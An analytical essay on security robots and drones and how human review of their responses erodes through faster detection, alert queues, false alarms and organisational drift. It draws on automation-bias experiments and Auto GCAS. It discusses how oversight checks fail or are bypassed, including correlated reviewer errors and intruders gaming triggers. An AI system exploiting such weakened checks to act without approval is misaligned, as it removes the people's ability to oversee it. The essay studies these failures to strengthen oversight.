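# From monitoring-only robots to autonomous response: why the boundary between observing and acting is hard to hold

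## What monitoring-only robots do and what counts as acting

A security robot is a mobile machine that patrols a site with cameras and other sensors and alerts people when its software detects something out of place. Shopping centres, apartment complexes, data centres and police forces use these robots, usually on the understanding that the robot watches and a person decides what to do. Alexander Rugaev, an entrepreneur and venture capital investor, put this in especially strong terms in his Observer column *Why Robots Observe, But Humans Still Decide* (April 2026). He wrote that the robot dogs guarding American data centres make no decisions of their own, that people handle any response to a threat, and that the same rule holds from Dubai to New York: "robots observe, humans decide."

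That is a claim about every deployment, so a single counterexample would disprove it if taken literally. The more interesting question is whether the rule can last where it does hold, once detection gets faster, alerts multiply and few people remain to read them. Both questions require defined terms. A monitoring-only robot may patrol, record, detect and report, but may not intervene. An autonomous response is an intervention that the machine starts based on its own detection, without a person approving that particular intervention. Much of the difficulty comes from machines that do somewhat more than report but much less than use force.

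### The machines and the people behind them

The best-known wheeled patrol robot is the K5, from the American company Knightscope. It weighs 420 pounds, stands over five feet tall and travels at up to 3 miles an hour, a walking pace. It carries four high-definition cameras, a thermal camera and four microphones, and it navigates with lidar (which measures distance by laser) and sonar. Its software detects people, licence plates and heat. Besides its sensors, it has a loudspeaker and strobe lights.

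When the K5 flags something, the customer's staff get a text, an email or a phone call, according to Knightscope's *See, Hear, and Speak*. They can open the live video in a browser and talk to whoever is there, for example to tell a trespasser to leave. Customers can also pay Knightscope's remote analysts to handle the alerts. If the customer is a police agency, the feed can go straight to 911 dispatchers or assigned officers, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Knightscope K5 robot*. To do more than talk, the person monitoring the feed has to send someone.

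Robot dogs have four legs and can manage stairs and rough ground. One of the best known is Spot, made by Boston Dynamics, which told reporters that interest from data centres had risen sharply over the previous year. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) gives a price of $175,000 to $300,000, depending on the client's needs. Besides guarding sites, Spot looks for leaks and maps construction work. On a security patrol, it follows a set routine when it detects a person: it pauses, turns on its lights, takes ordinary, panoramic and thermal pictures, sends an alert and walks on. Boston Dynamics' *See Spot in action as it supports event security teams* (2026) describes this routine in connection with the 2026 World Cup, where Spot patrolled the broadcast centre in Dallas and the New York–New Jersey stadium, and trained staff made the final review of what it found. Boston Dynamics'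 *Perimeter Security Inspection* describes its use at industrial sites, where it can also check for propped doors and damaged fencing, and an operator can take over the controls to look more closely. Electrek (2026) reported that Asylon, which sells Spot to security customers as the DroneDog, adds a staffed remote centre whose analysts can escalate an incident and direct the response.

People steer some robot dogs remotely. Undaunted Robotics, an Atlanta start-up, has staff who watch a property's cameras and steer the robots. At another Atlanta complex, the person watching and driving the robot dog sits in Bogotá, Colombia, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex*. To a trespasser, these robots may look the same as ones that walk their own routes.

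Some drones are kept in a dock, a box that charges them and opens when a patrol is due or an alarm goes off. Skydio, the largest American drone maker, says in its *FAQs about site security* that its drone is in the air less than 20 seconds after the alarm and sends colour and thermal video to a remote operator, who can run up to four aircraft at once. Spotlights and speakers are optional attachments. Flock Safety launched a rival system for private sites in September 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Flock Safety Launches Flock Aerodome Drone as Automated Security Solution* (2025).

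### The response ladder

The response ladder is the series of steps between a camera that records and a machine that kills. Most steps affect the person in front of the machine more than the step below does.

At the bottom the robot records. The K5's standard subscription includes 30 days of stored video, and nobody need ever look at it.

Next it alerts, as Spot does when it photographs a person at a stadium fence. Someone or something has to decide which events deserve a warning, so alerting is more than pure observation. In the K5's early days, a person largely made that decision. eWeek's *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun* reported that somebody had to look at the alert in a browser and respond if necessary. Knightscope now advertises software agents that sort events and close the routine ones before any human sees them. Its page *The Autonomous Security Force*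 puts the share of these routine events at 90%. That figure is a sales claim, and the same page lists Signals, the platform meant to tie the filtering together, among products still under development. But if the filter works as advertised, software decides which events a human never sees, and Rugaev's formula doesn't account for that decision.

At the next level, the robot speaks. Knightscope's description of its system includes automated voice warnings, which go out without human intervention when an event is close to escalating. At Undaunted, by contrast, a person speaks through every robot, chief executive Bryan Dinner told WSB-TV. A recorded voice ordering someone to leave is a mild response, but it is still an autonomous one, because it is directed at a particular person based on what the machine detected and is meant to change what that person does next. Read literally, the Observer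 claim therefore already conflicts with what a leading manufacturer offers for sale. A defender could reply that Rugaev was thinking of physical force. Limited to force, the claim is much harder to fault, but it is also much narrower.

The next step is following a person. In May 2026, robot dogs helped police catch a suspect after car break-ins at an Atlanta apartment complex. Robotics and Automation News (2026), relying on a local television report, wrote that the patrol systems responded automatically and that one robot followed the fleeing suspects while another alerted the police. Dinner instead told WSB-TV that staff saw someone trying to break into cars, called the police and sent the robots. Dinner has an interest in that version because Undaunted markets human control as a virtue, but he is also in a better position to know. A person was probably using the robot to follow the suspects.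 Skydio's tracking software is a clearer example of a machine following someone by itself. Once locked onto a person, the drone keeps its distance, steers around obstacles and finds them again after losing sight of them, while the operator thinks about what to do.

Launching a drone is the next step up, though the order is rough, since a drone overhead may bother someone less than a robot dog following close behind. Skydio's *Site Security* states both that alarms launch flights automatically and that a remote operator authorises each flight. Both can be true if the alarm prepares the flight and the operator releases it. The operator would then have to understand the alarm and approve the flight within the promised 20 seconds, minus the time the drone needs to take off, possibly with three other drones already in the air.

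At a higher level of response, the system locks a door or blocks a path. The clearest example is ZeroEyes, which sells software that scans video from fixed cameras in schools for visible guns. According to Fox News, staff at its operations centre check the image, and once they confirm a gun, the alert goes out within three to five seconds and the buildings lock down automatically. A robot can also block a path with its body. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that in 2024 Massachusetts police sent Spot, driven by a trooper, to corner a man in Hyannis who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers.

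Less-lethal force means tools such as tear gas that subdue people without being designed to kill them. In Hyannis, the police brought the gas themselves. Kelly also found contract records showing that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had spent around $78,000 on a robot that does similar work to Spot and can deploy smoke bombs, made by the Canadian firm Icor Technology. Smoke is at the mild end of this rung, and some people would put it one rung lower.

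The highest level of action is lethal force, and the examples are military. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) is named after an operation by uncrewed ground vehicles, the wheeled or tracked robots that both armies now use. RAND notes that most of these vehicles still have a remote operator, who must keep a constant control link.

Knightscope publishes its own seven-level ladder, which is easy to confuse with the response ladder. The company's first three levels (detection, sorting by software agents, and coordination among machines, including the voice warnings) run without people. Remote analysts and their supervisors handle the next two, an on-site guard the sixth, and the police the seventh. Knightscope's ladder ranks events by who handles them, while the response ladder ranks them by what happens to the person on the receiving end. A machine can in principle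 act at any level of the response ladder, with or without a human in charge.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the human's part in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can stop an action, and a person out of the loop learns of it afterwards. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the person's causal role is what matters, and that it is misleading to think of these terms as distances from the controls. Someone is in the loop, working as a gate, if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. Someone is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but they could step in to prevent, change or override it, a role Baum and Laux call a switch.

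Needing an operator's approval differs from giving the operator time to veto in what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose an alarm goes off at three in the morning and the drone operator has left the desk. The drone stays in its box if the flight needs approval, but it flies if the operator merely has ten seconds to cancel. The screen, the operator's training and the job title could be identical in both cases. Baum and Laux point out that a standard scale of automation, published in 2000, puts approval and a limited time to veto on neighbouring levels, as though the second were just slightly more automatic. The example supports their view that the step between those levels changes the human's role in kind.

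The answer also depends on which decision is in question. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a student project in which a patrol robot automatically goes to any spot where the system has flagged someone lying down, loitering or trespassing. An officer then looks at the video and either confirms the emergency or dismisses it. The police are called only if the officer confirms, but the robot is sent without anyone's approval. In the school lockdowns, a person must confirm the gun before the doors lock by themselves, so the locking is automatic but is not an autonomous response.

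Some people can influence the machine only before or after the event. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to intervene, though someone may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance. A security manager who sets the hours for automated voice warnings has that kind of influence. A supervisor who reads the logs each week and adjusts the settings also has it, but with a delay. Baum and Laux count both as being on the loop because each can change how the system behaves in future. For the incident itself, the supervisor is out of the loop in the sense used here, because they read the logs after any mistaken warning has already been given.

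Having a person in the loop does not guarantee useful oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, summarise Baum and Laux as arguing that an approval step someone passes as a matter of routine supplies no oversight. An attentive person with a working veto may protect people better than a bored one who has to approve each action. At VOLT, which sells camera software to schools, trained staff review each flagged clip, including a few seconds on either side of the incident, before the company alerts anyone. Its chief executive told Education Week (2025) that the aim was to let them make a "quick, split-second decision" without mistakes. This is a real approval step, but it is unclear how much judgement staff can exercise in that time.

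In psychology, automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking other evidence. Automation complacency means watching a machine less closely when it is usually right.

### A new tool, a weaker check or a wider trigger

When people say that a security robot has become more autonomous or more dangerous, they may mean that it has gained a new tool, that human oversight has weakened, or that more things now trigger a response. These changes can happen separately and call for different remedies.

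A new tool moves the machine up the ladder. Fitting a robot with a smoke launcher does this, and so does teaching it to get through doors: The Robot Report describes a Spot update that lets the robot pass access-controlled doors, 2,500 of which it had opened for 18 test customers. Neither change says anything about who decides. Take the police version of Spot, which an officer steers with a tablet while watching its camera, and imagine it carrying tear gas. If the gas goes off only when the officer presses a button, then an officer who does nothing releases no gas. The human is as much a gate as when the robot carried only a camera. The same goes for a remotely driven military vehicle with a gun. It may be a terrible weapon, and there may be excellent reasons to forbid it, but it has a new tool and the old human check. Calling it an autonomous weapon gets the objection wrong. (RAND does name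 autonomy as the alternative to control links that jamming or bad terrain can cut. Taking that alternative for the gun would be a further change, to the check.)

Human oversight of a security robot can be weakened without changing its hardware. Robotic Assistance Devices, an American maker of security robots and fixed towers, sells a software agent called SARA. Staff in a monitoring centre normally review the footage that analytics have flagged, decide what it means, and then speak to the person on camera or call the police. TMA's *RAD Launches SARA™, the AI-driven Speaking Autonomous Responsive Agent* announces that the software takes over these tasks and cuts monitoring costs by more than 90%, which is the seller's own figure. SecurityInformed describes the product as making decisions and issuing commands "without requiring human input". From January 2025 the company offered SARA as an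 upgrade for all its devices, including ones already installed, so a tower that had carried a guard's voice could switch to the software's without looking any different to people walking past.

The check can also weaken when one operator handles several drones. An operator who approves flights for four drones must still approve each flight, but has less attention to give to each drone. Skydio advertised a demonstration in March 2026, *Live security demo* (2026), with the tagline "Four drones. Two states. One operator."

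A robot's trigger can be widened without changing its tool or the operator's check. Novva, a data-centre company that uses Spot, built a service on OpenAI's models to help its existing security systems detect vehicles with missing licence plates. Skydio's software accepts signals from any system that can send an alert, so a drone bought to look at fence breaches can later fly in response to a door contact or an unexpected badge swipe. Each new source may be sensible, but together they mean that the machine observes more people for slighter reasons. They also give the same operator more alerts to judge, which indirectly weakens the operator's check.

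Slippage is a move toward action through small changes of these kinds, without anyone deciding on the move as a whole. A site might buy a patrol robot with a loudspeaker for greeting visitors, connect it to the door alarms a year later, and then accept a software upgrade that lets it respond to the alarms at night because the night shift is hard to fill. The robot would then be ordering people off the premises based on its own detection, although nobody had ever approved that arrangement.

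This is also why a promise about weapons covers less than it seems to. Jalopnik's *Robot Dogs Corner Car Break-In Suspect In Apartment Trash Compactor* reported that Dinner has said Undaunted will never put offensive weapons on its robots. There is no reason to doubt that promise, and the company also advertises its human pilots. But the promise only limits what the robots carry, so Undaunted could keep it and still replace all of those pilots with software.

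## Theory: why faster detection puts pressure on the human decision

### The time budget

An intruder climbs a fence and needs 40 seconds to reach a door. Those 40 seconds are the site's time budget, the time between the first detectable sign of a threat and the moment a response is too late. The security software takes 15 seconds to recognise the intruder. An operator then spends 20 seconds looking at the video before locking the door remotely, which leaves a margin of 5 seconds. If the site buys software that recognises the intruder in 2 seconds and the operator still takes 20, the margin grows to 18 seconds.

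Faster detection has made the operator's job easier, because the operator can now take up to 38 seconds to decide instead of 25. But the operator looks worse on a chart of where the time goes, because the human check now takes up 20 of the 22 seconds before the door locks (91%), compared with 20 of 35 before (57%). A manager who wants a faster system will look at those 20 seconds, because little else is left to cut.

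Removing the operator would save 20 seconds with either the old system or the new one. In this example that makes no difference, because the door locks in time even with the operator involved. But a sales pitch could make the operator look even worse by quoting the speedup as a ratio. Without the operator, the old system would have responded about 2.3 times as fast (15 seconds instead of 35), and the new one would respond 11 times as fast (2 seconds instead of 22).

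In some cases, however, faster detection creates a new reason to skip the video check. Suppose the door has no remote lock and a guard needs 30 seconds to run to it. With the old software, which takes 15 seconds to detect someone, the guard arrives after 45 seconds, which is too late even if nobody checks the video. With the new software, the guard arrives in time without the check (32 seconds) but too late with it (52 seconds). The site could still send the guard at once and call them back if the video shows a fox.

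### Faster threats and lost links

The human check comes under pressure when it takes longer than the time available. If the intruder is a drone that crosses the same ground in 12 seconds, instead of a person on foot, a 20-second check is too slow even if the software detects the drone instantly. Faster detection can't solve this, so the site has to look further out, shorten the check or let the machine act.

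Military pilots face an extreme version of this problem. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a test in late 2025 in which the AI aboard an experimental jet detected a simulated surface-to-air missile and the jet evaded it. The project pushed pilots to give the AI control in the cockpit. This makes sense when a missile leaves little time for a human decision, but the argument doesn't transfer to most security sites, because burglars move no faster than they did thirty years ago. A company that uses this argument should say which of its threats has become faster.

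If the radio link is lost, the operator's approval cannot arrive, however long the time budget is. Designers have to decide in advance what the robot does then, and the answer depends mostly on Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch. A robot that needs approval stands still, as the drone stayed in its box when the operator had left the desk, but one that acts unless someone vetoes it carries on. Its operator has then gone from on the loop to out of the loop, although nobody has changed a setting.

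Having the robot stop when it loses its link is also a risk. An intruder may have cut the link on purpose, as both armies in Ukraine do by jamming, and the robot then stops responding just when it is needed. This gives the owner a reason to let the robot do some things by itself, such as continue recording or return to its dock, but not everything. Fixed equipment can use a cable instead of a wireless link.

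### Queues

So far the operator has had nothing else to do. The simplest mathematical model of a queue, which textbooks call M/M/1, has a single operator who takes alerts in the order they arrive. Alerts come at random, and the checks vary in length around an average. If λ alerts arrive per hour and an operator working without a break could check μ per hour, the average wait before a check begins is

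λ / (μ × (μ − λ)) hours.

If checks last 45 seconds on average, μ is 80 an hour. At 60 alerts an hour, the average wait is 60/(80 × 20) hours, or 135 seconds. At 72 alerts an hour, it is 72/(80 × 8) hours, or 405 seconds. A fifth more alerts triples the wait because the operator's spare capacity falls from 20 checks an hour to 8, so each random burst takes much longer to clear. At 80 alerts an hour, there is no spare capacity and the queue grows without limit.

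Both waits are far longer than the intruder's 40 seconds. With detection at 2 seconds, the operator in this model finishes in time for about 19% of alerts when there are 60 an hour, and for 8% when there are 72. With the old 15-second software, the operator would have finished in time for 13% at 60 an hour. Detecting intruders 13 seconds faster therefore adds six percentage points, which is less than the eleven lost when alerts rise by twelve an hour. A site that buys a faster detector and connects more sensors to it may well respond more slowly.

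A second operator working from the same queue would cut the 405-second wait to about 11 seconds, but the site would have to pay another salary. The existing operator could bring the wait back to 135 seconds by shortening each check from 45 seconds to 39, with no visible expense and no need for a manager's approval. Where the night shift is already hard to fill, a site is more likely to end up with hurried checks than with a second operator. Hurrying weakens the human check even though the rules still require it.

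The model is crude. If every check took exactly 45 seconds, average waits would be half as long, and sorting alerts by urgency would shorten the wait for urgent ones. But real alerts arrive in bunches (wind shaking a fence can set off every sensor along it), which makes waits longer. The steep rise in waits as the operator approaches full capacity matters more than the exact figures.

### Why most alarms are false

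Even a good detector fills the operator's queue with false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose one event in 10,000 is a real threat, and the detector catches 99% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. Among 10,000 events, it will raise on average 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,999), so about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

The cause is the base rate, which is how often threats occur. Harmless events are so much more common than threats that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. Reducing false positives therefore helps much more than improving sensitivity. Even a detector that caught every threat would be wrong in about 99 of every 100 alarms if its false-positive rate stayed the same. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one alarm in 11 is real, and at 0.01% about half are.

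False positives also lengthen the queue. If the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, the number of alarms rises by about a fifth, for example from 60 to 72 an hour. This small change in the rate triples the operator's average wait. Faster detection can cause such a change, because software that decides after 2 seconds has seen less of what a person is doing than software that waits 15. Unless the faster software is better in other ways, it will make more mistakes.

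At 60 alerts an hour, this operator sees a real threat about once every 100 minutes, after roughly a hundred false alarms. An operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99% of the time.

### A rule for acting without a check

These quantities make it possible to work out when a machine should act without waiting for a person. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. Let C be the extra harm from acting on a false alarm, compared with checking first, and let L be the extra loss from waiting for the check when the alarm is real. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting at once is therefore better when

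p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

With 1 alarm in 100 real, L must exceed about 101 times C. If locking a door on an innocent person does harm worth $50, then waiting for the check must cost more than about $5,050, on average, whenever the intruder is real. The required ratio falls quickly as the detector makes fewer false alarms:

| False-positive rate | Alarms per 10,000 events | Share of alarms that are real | L must exceed |
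|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 1% | 101 × C |
| 0.1% | 11 | 9% | 10 × C |
| 0.01% | 2 | 50% | 1 × C |

L is only the damage that the delay adds, not all the damage that the threat could do. In the opening example the operator finishes with 18 seconds to spare, so L is zero and the machine should never act alone, however dangerous the intruder is. If the same alarm waits in a queue for 135 seconds, L may be most of what the intruder came to steal or break. Only the staffing differs between the two cases, so a company that cuts its monitoring staff can create the conditions under which automatic action looks justified.

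C also depends on how well the person checks. Suppose a tired operator approves 90% of the false alarms, a kind of error that experiments on automation bias have measured. The check then prevents only a tenth of the harm it should, so skipping it adds only a tenth as much harm. By the rule, L now needs to exceed only about ten times the full harm of a mistaken action, instead of 101 times. Neglecting the check therefore strengthens the case for removing it. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the option of repairing the check.

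Even an attentive operator may catch fewer errors than expected, because some things fool both people and machines. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) analyzes this problem in software that AI models write, defend and test. The chance that an error gets past two checkers equals the product of their average error rates only if they fail independently. If the same cases are hard for both, the covariance of their errors must be added to that product. For example, a gun detector might wrongly flag 1% of harmless clips, and a reviewer might wrongly confirm 5% of harmless clips picked at random. If their errors were independent, there would be 5 confirmed false alarms per 10,000 harmless clips. But the reviewer sees only the clips that fooled the software, such as a man carrying a long umbrella at dusk. If the reviewer confirms 30% of those, the number rises to 30. Ghanem adds that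 a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

Ghanem also makes an argument in favour of automation, that in software an independent check can come from a differently built model or a tool that applies fixed rules instead of from a person. A security site could require a camera and a door contact to both register the same intrusion, which would raise p before the system acts against anyone. People would still decide what the system should treat as a fault (or here, as an intruder), be accountable for the result, and be able to stop the system.

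### How organisations drift

Few sites will estimate C and L. The theoretical basis for the idea of slippage comes from decades of safety research on how organisations arrive at arrangements that nobody chose.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from the financial boundary, and workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from the workload boundary. As people try small variations in how they do things, these pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary.

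This migration is hard to notice in a system with several layers of protection, because breaking one defence usually has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments dealt with harbours, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the crew's work, and each tried to save money or time. None could see how its savings combined with everyone else's. Rasmussen argues that removing the final mistake would probably only have postponed such an accident, since some other ordinary variation would have set it off later.

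A monitored security robot has the same structure. The software flags someone, the operator checks the video, and a guard takes a last look on site. If the operator starts approving alerts after a glance, the guard finds that the person is a cleaner and leaves, so no harm follows and no one files a report. The site may then decide that it doesn't need the guard either, even though the guard's checks helped keep the record clean. Because nearly all alerts are false, an operator who dismisses them carelessly will also go a long time without any sign of a mistake.

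Under Rasmussen's model, the 18 seconds that faster detection freed up will probably not stay free. He warns that people tend to use up added safety margins, and cites research on drivers who adapted to anti-lock brakes in ways that offset the benefit. A manager who sees an operator with time to spare may assign that operator a second site. Safety campaigns counteract this pressure, but only while somebody keeps them going. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. A security firm could plant staged intrusions and harmless decoys among the real alerts and record how many the operator judges correctly, so that a decline in the human check would show up before it hurt anyone.

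Rasmussen based this theory on accident reports and court records, which exist because something went badly wrong. A company that drifted for a while and then corrected itself leaves no such record, so the method can't show how often drift ends in disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the idea into a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. This is evidence that the theory's assumptions lead to its conclusion, but not that real organisations meet those assumptions. Rasmussen also describes field studies of aircraft carriers, where crews working at high tempo had deliberately overlapping duties and covered for one another's errors. Economic and workload pressures are common, but organisations can resist them.

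Snook called a related process "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from what written procedures require. Snook developed the idea to explain why US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing 26 people. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) also reviewed the disaster. No machine had replaced the human decision in that case, so the theory supports a worry about weak human checks at least as much as one about machines.

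Departing from procedure is also often sensible. Rasmussen observes that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike just by doing so. An operator can reasonably stop opening alerts from a camera that faces a swaying branch. This becomes a problem when the camera detects a person and the alert goes unopened, despite the written assurance to the client in the procedure that someone views every alert.

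Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes other than the one for which it was approved. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more exactly as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that transforms the system without anyone noticing and is therefore open to dispute. On this account, each step looks like more of the same, but the system eventually becomes a different kind of thing, and by then the public has missed its chance to object. An example is a patrol robot that a company buys to look for leaks and later uses to check which employees are outside.

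Koops's idea fits a robot whose list of triggers keeps growing. It fits less well when a site weakens the human check without changing the robot's purpose. Snook's idea fits that case better, as long as the written rule still requires human approval.

An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems, and criticizes Koops and others for treating it as an exception. The ability to add functions is one of these systems' main features, so buyers should expect them to be repurposed. This seems right about patrol robots, which accept new software and sensor connections for as long as they are in use. If later uses are predictable, a council or landlord should ask about them before buying a robot, rather than wait for proof that creep has begun.

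Law tends to lag behind technology. Rasmussen noted in 1997 that technology was changing much faster than management, and management faster than legislation, and that regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. A software upgrade, by contrast, can change overnight whether a person or a robot speaks to a trespasser.

### Practitioners who plan to step back

Some engineers expect to reduce the human role deliberately. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, about AI in software-intensive systems. Nearly all treated human approval as the current default, but many expected people to move to supervision, stepping in only when something looked wrong. A consultant on underwater robots for the energy industry said that people should always be in the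 loop at the start, but that his firm could see how to "incrementally release the human" once confidence in the system had grown.

That phrase describes a plan in which each step is supposed to follow from evidence, unlike slippage. The same consultant described engineers who extended an underwater vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. After the third obstacle, the $5 million machine steered off course and triggered its kill switch. This happened during a test, and the safeguard worked. But the story shows how easily a careful programme of withdrawal can become careless, since the step the engineers skipped added no new capability.

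Other interviewees described limits unrelated to confidence. A bank's engineering lead said his or her company required a person in the loop for every AI system. A defence-surveillance architect said that national law, not the state of the technology, kept people responsible for lethal decisions, and that the law would change rapidly in an active conflict. If he is right, a legal limit may be relaxed when there is least time to decide and mistakes are most serious.

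Bosch and colleagues chose the interviewees for variety, and most of them build software for offices, banks and telephone networks. Their answers are evidence of what some experienced engineers expect, but they don't establish that security firms will do the same. Bosch and colleagues argue that an AI system's authority should match the organisation's ability to test, contain and supervise it, and they don't regard more autonomy as progress in itself. Giving a system too much authority is dangerous, but supervising it too much wastes effort, so under their approach a well-tested system with a narrow job could reasonably act without human approval.

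### The case for letting the machine act

Machines that act without approval already save lives, and in at least two fields they do better than warnings. Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2017 that cars with a collision warning alone had 27% fewer crashes in which they hit the car ahead, while cars that also braked automatically had 50% fewer. For crashes that injured someone, the reductions were 20% and 56%. The cars came from different makers and had different buyers, so braking may not account for the whole gap. A driver looking at a phone may hear the warning and still react too late.

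Fighter aircraft are an even clearer case. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. These crashes happen when pilots black out under high acceleration, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. The system continuously compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override the recovery but does not have to approve it. In one recorded case, an F-16 student passed out during a training manoeuvre, and the system began the recovery as he was coming round.

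The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (November 2025) counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. Lockheed Martin had already counted 12 F-16s, with 13 pilots aboard, several years earlier, so the newer figure may be out of date and too low. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version of the system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

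The US Navy has tried the alternative in its Super Hornets, which carry a system that warns pilots about terrain but leaves the flying to them. *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (The Aviationist, 2025) quotes the Navy's judgement that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. Aviation Week reported that the Navy requested $18 million in its 2026 budget to add automatic recovery, and later reported that installation will now begin. A rule requiring human approval would be hard to defend for these aircraft, because an unconscious pilot could not approve the recovery.

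Auto GCAS passes the threshold rule easily. Its alarms are very likely to be real because it waits until the last instant. Delay would destroy the aircraft and kill the pilot, so L is enormous, while a mistaken pull-up usually causes a few seconds of unwanted flying. Waiting also leaves the pilot in control until the time budget runs out. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* describes a version that prompts the pilot, takes temporary control if there is no response, and then hands control back.

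If a security firm copied this arrangement and let its robot act only when the operator failed to answer in time, the robot in the queue described above would act on its own nearly 50 times an hour, because about 81% of the 60 alerts each hour would run past the 38-second limit. About 99% of those actions would be mistakes. A pilot's failure to respond a second before impact is strong evidence that something is wrong in the cockpit, but an operator who doesn't respond is usually just busy.

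The aircraft system's trigger is also much narrower. Auto GCAS uses a stored map of the ground to predict whether a flight path will meet it, whereas a robot looking for "loitering" or "suspicious behaviour" has to guess a stranger's intentions. "A person inside the fence after midnight" is a better trigger, although a cleaner or an employee collecting a forgotten laptop would still set it off.

It takes work to establish that a system's false-alarm rate is low. Before the Marine Corps put a similar system on its older F/A-18s, one squadron flew 16 missions over desert and mountains to see whether it would issue false warnings or pull up unnecessarily, The Defense Post reported. Separate tests checked whether it prevented crashes. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes one recovery in which the system took control seconds before a simulated impact.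 Buyers of security robots could similarly ask how many times per thousand hours of patrol the robot challenged someone who had every right to be there.

A security robot also has to deal with adversaries. Ghanem lists exposure to them as one of five criteria for deciding how much a machine may do alone, along with consequence, reversibility, time-criticality and how easily the result can be verified. An intruder can learn what sets off the robot, trigger it repeatedly until the staff switch it off, or use its automatic locks to trap a guard on the wrong side of a door. A false-alarm rate measured in a quiet trial is therefore a poor guide to how often false alarms will occur when someone is causing them on purpose.

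The harms and benefits of a robot's action can also fall on different people, unlike with Auto GCAS, which protects the same pilot who endures its unnecessary pull-ups. When a robot wrongly orders a teenager off a pavement, the teenager bears C and the property owner avoids L. An owner who sets the threshold alone will tend to undercount the harm to strangers, so the robot will act too readily even if the owner applies the formula correctly.

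Some robot responses could still meet the conditions reasonably well. At a fenced site that should be empty at night, turning on a light or playing a recorded warning is brief, and a mistake does little harm. An automatic door lock might also qualify if people can always get out and an operator can release it at once. Following someone is harder to justify, because it can go on for a long time and may frighten an innocent person into running, which the software would treat as further grounds for pursuit. Smoke or tear gas fails on reversibility alone, because it can't be removed once someone has inhaled it.

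## Experiments: how well people check a machine's warnings

Keeping a person in the loop only helps if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how often people notice. They usually give volunteers a computer aid that is mostly right, plant a few errors in it, and count how many the volunteers fail to catch. They distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone misses an event because the machine raised no alarm, as when a security operator overlooks an intruder the software never flagged. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong alarm or instruction even though better information is available, as when the operator orders a cleaner off the premises because the software flagged them.

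### Relying on an aid that is usually right

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were never wrong.

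The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map, which showed the correct reading on the same screen throughout. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

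Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because the aid helped a lot with the 88 events it got right. An employer who cared only about the total number of errors should buy the aid. But the errors students made with it fell on the events where the software failed. That is worse on a security site, where a burglar can look for the camera's blind spot, than in this simulator, where nobody was trying to exploit the software's failures.

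The students thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the real figure was 94%. They still followed most of the wrong ones, so blind faith doesn't explain these results. The students who followed the most wrong instructions also tended to agree that the aid had let them offload responsibility. They answered that question after the flights, though, so some may have just been describing what they had done.

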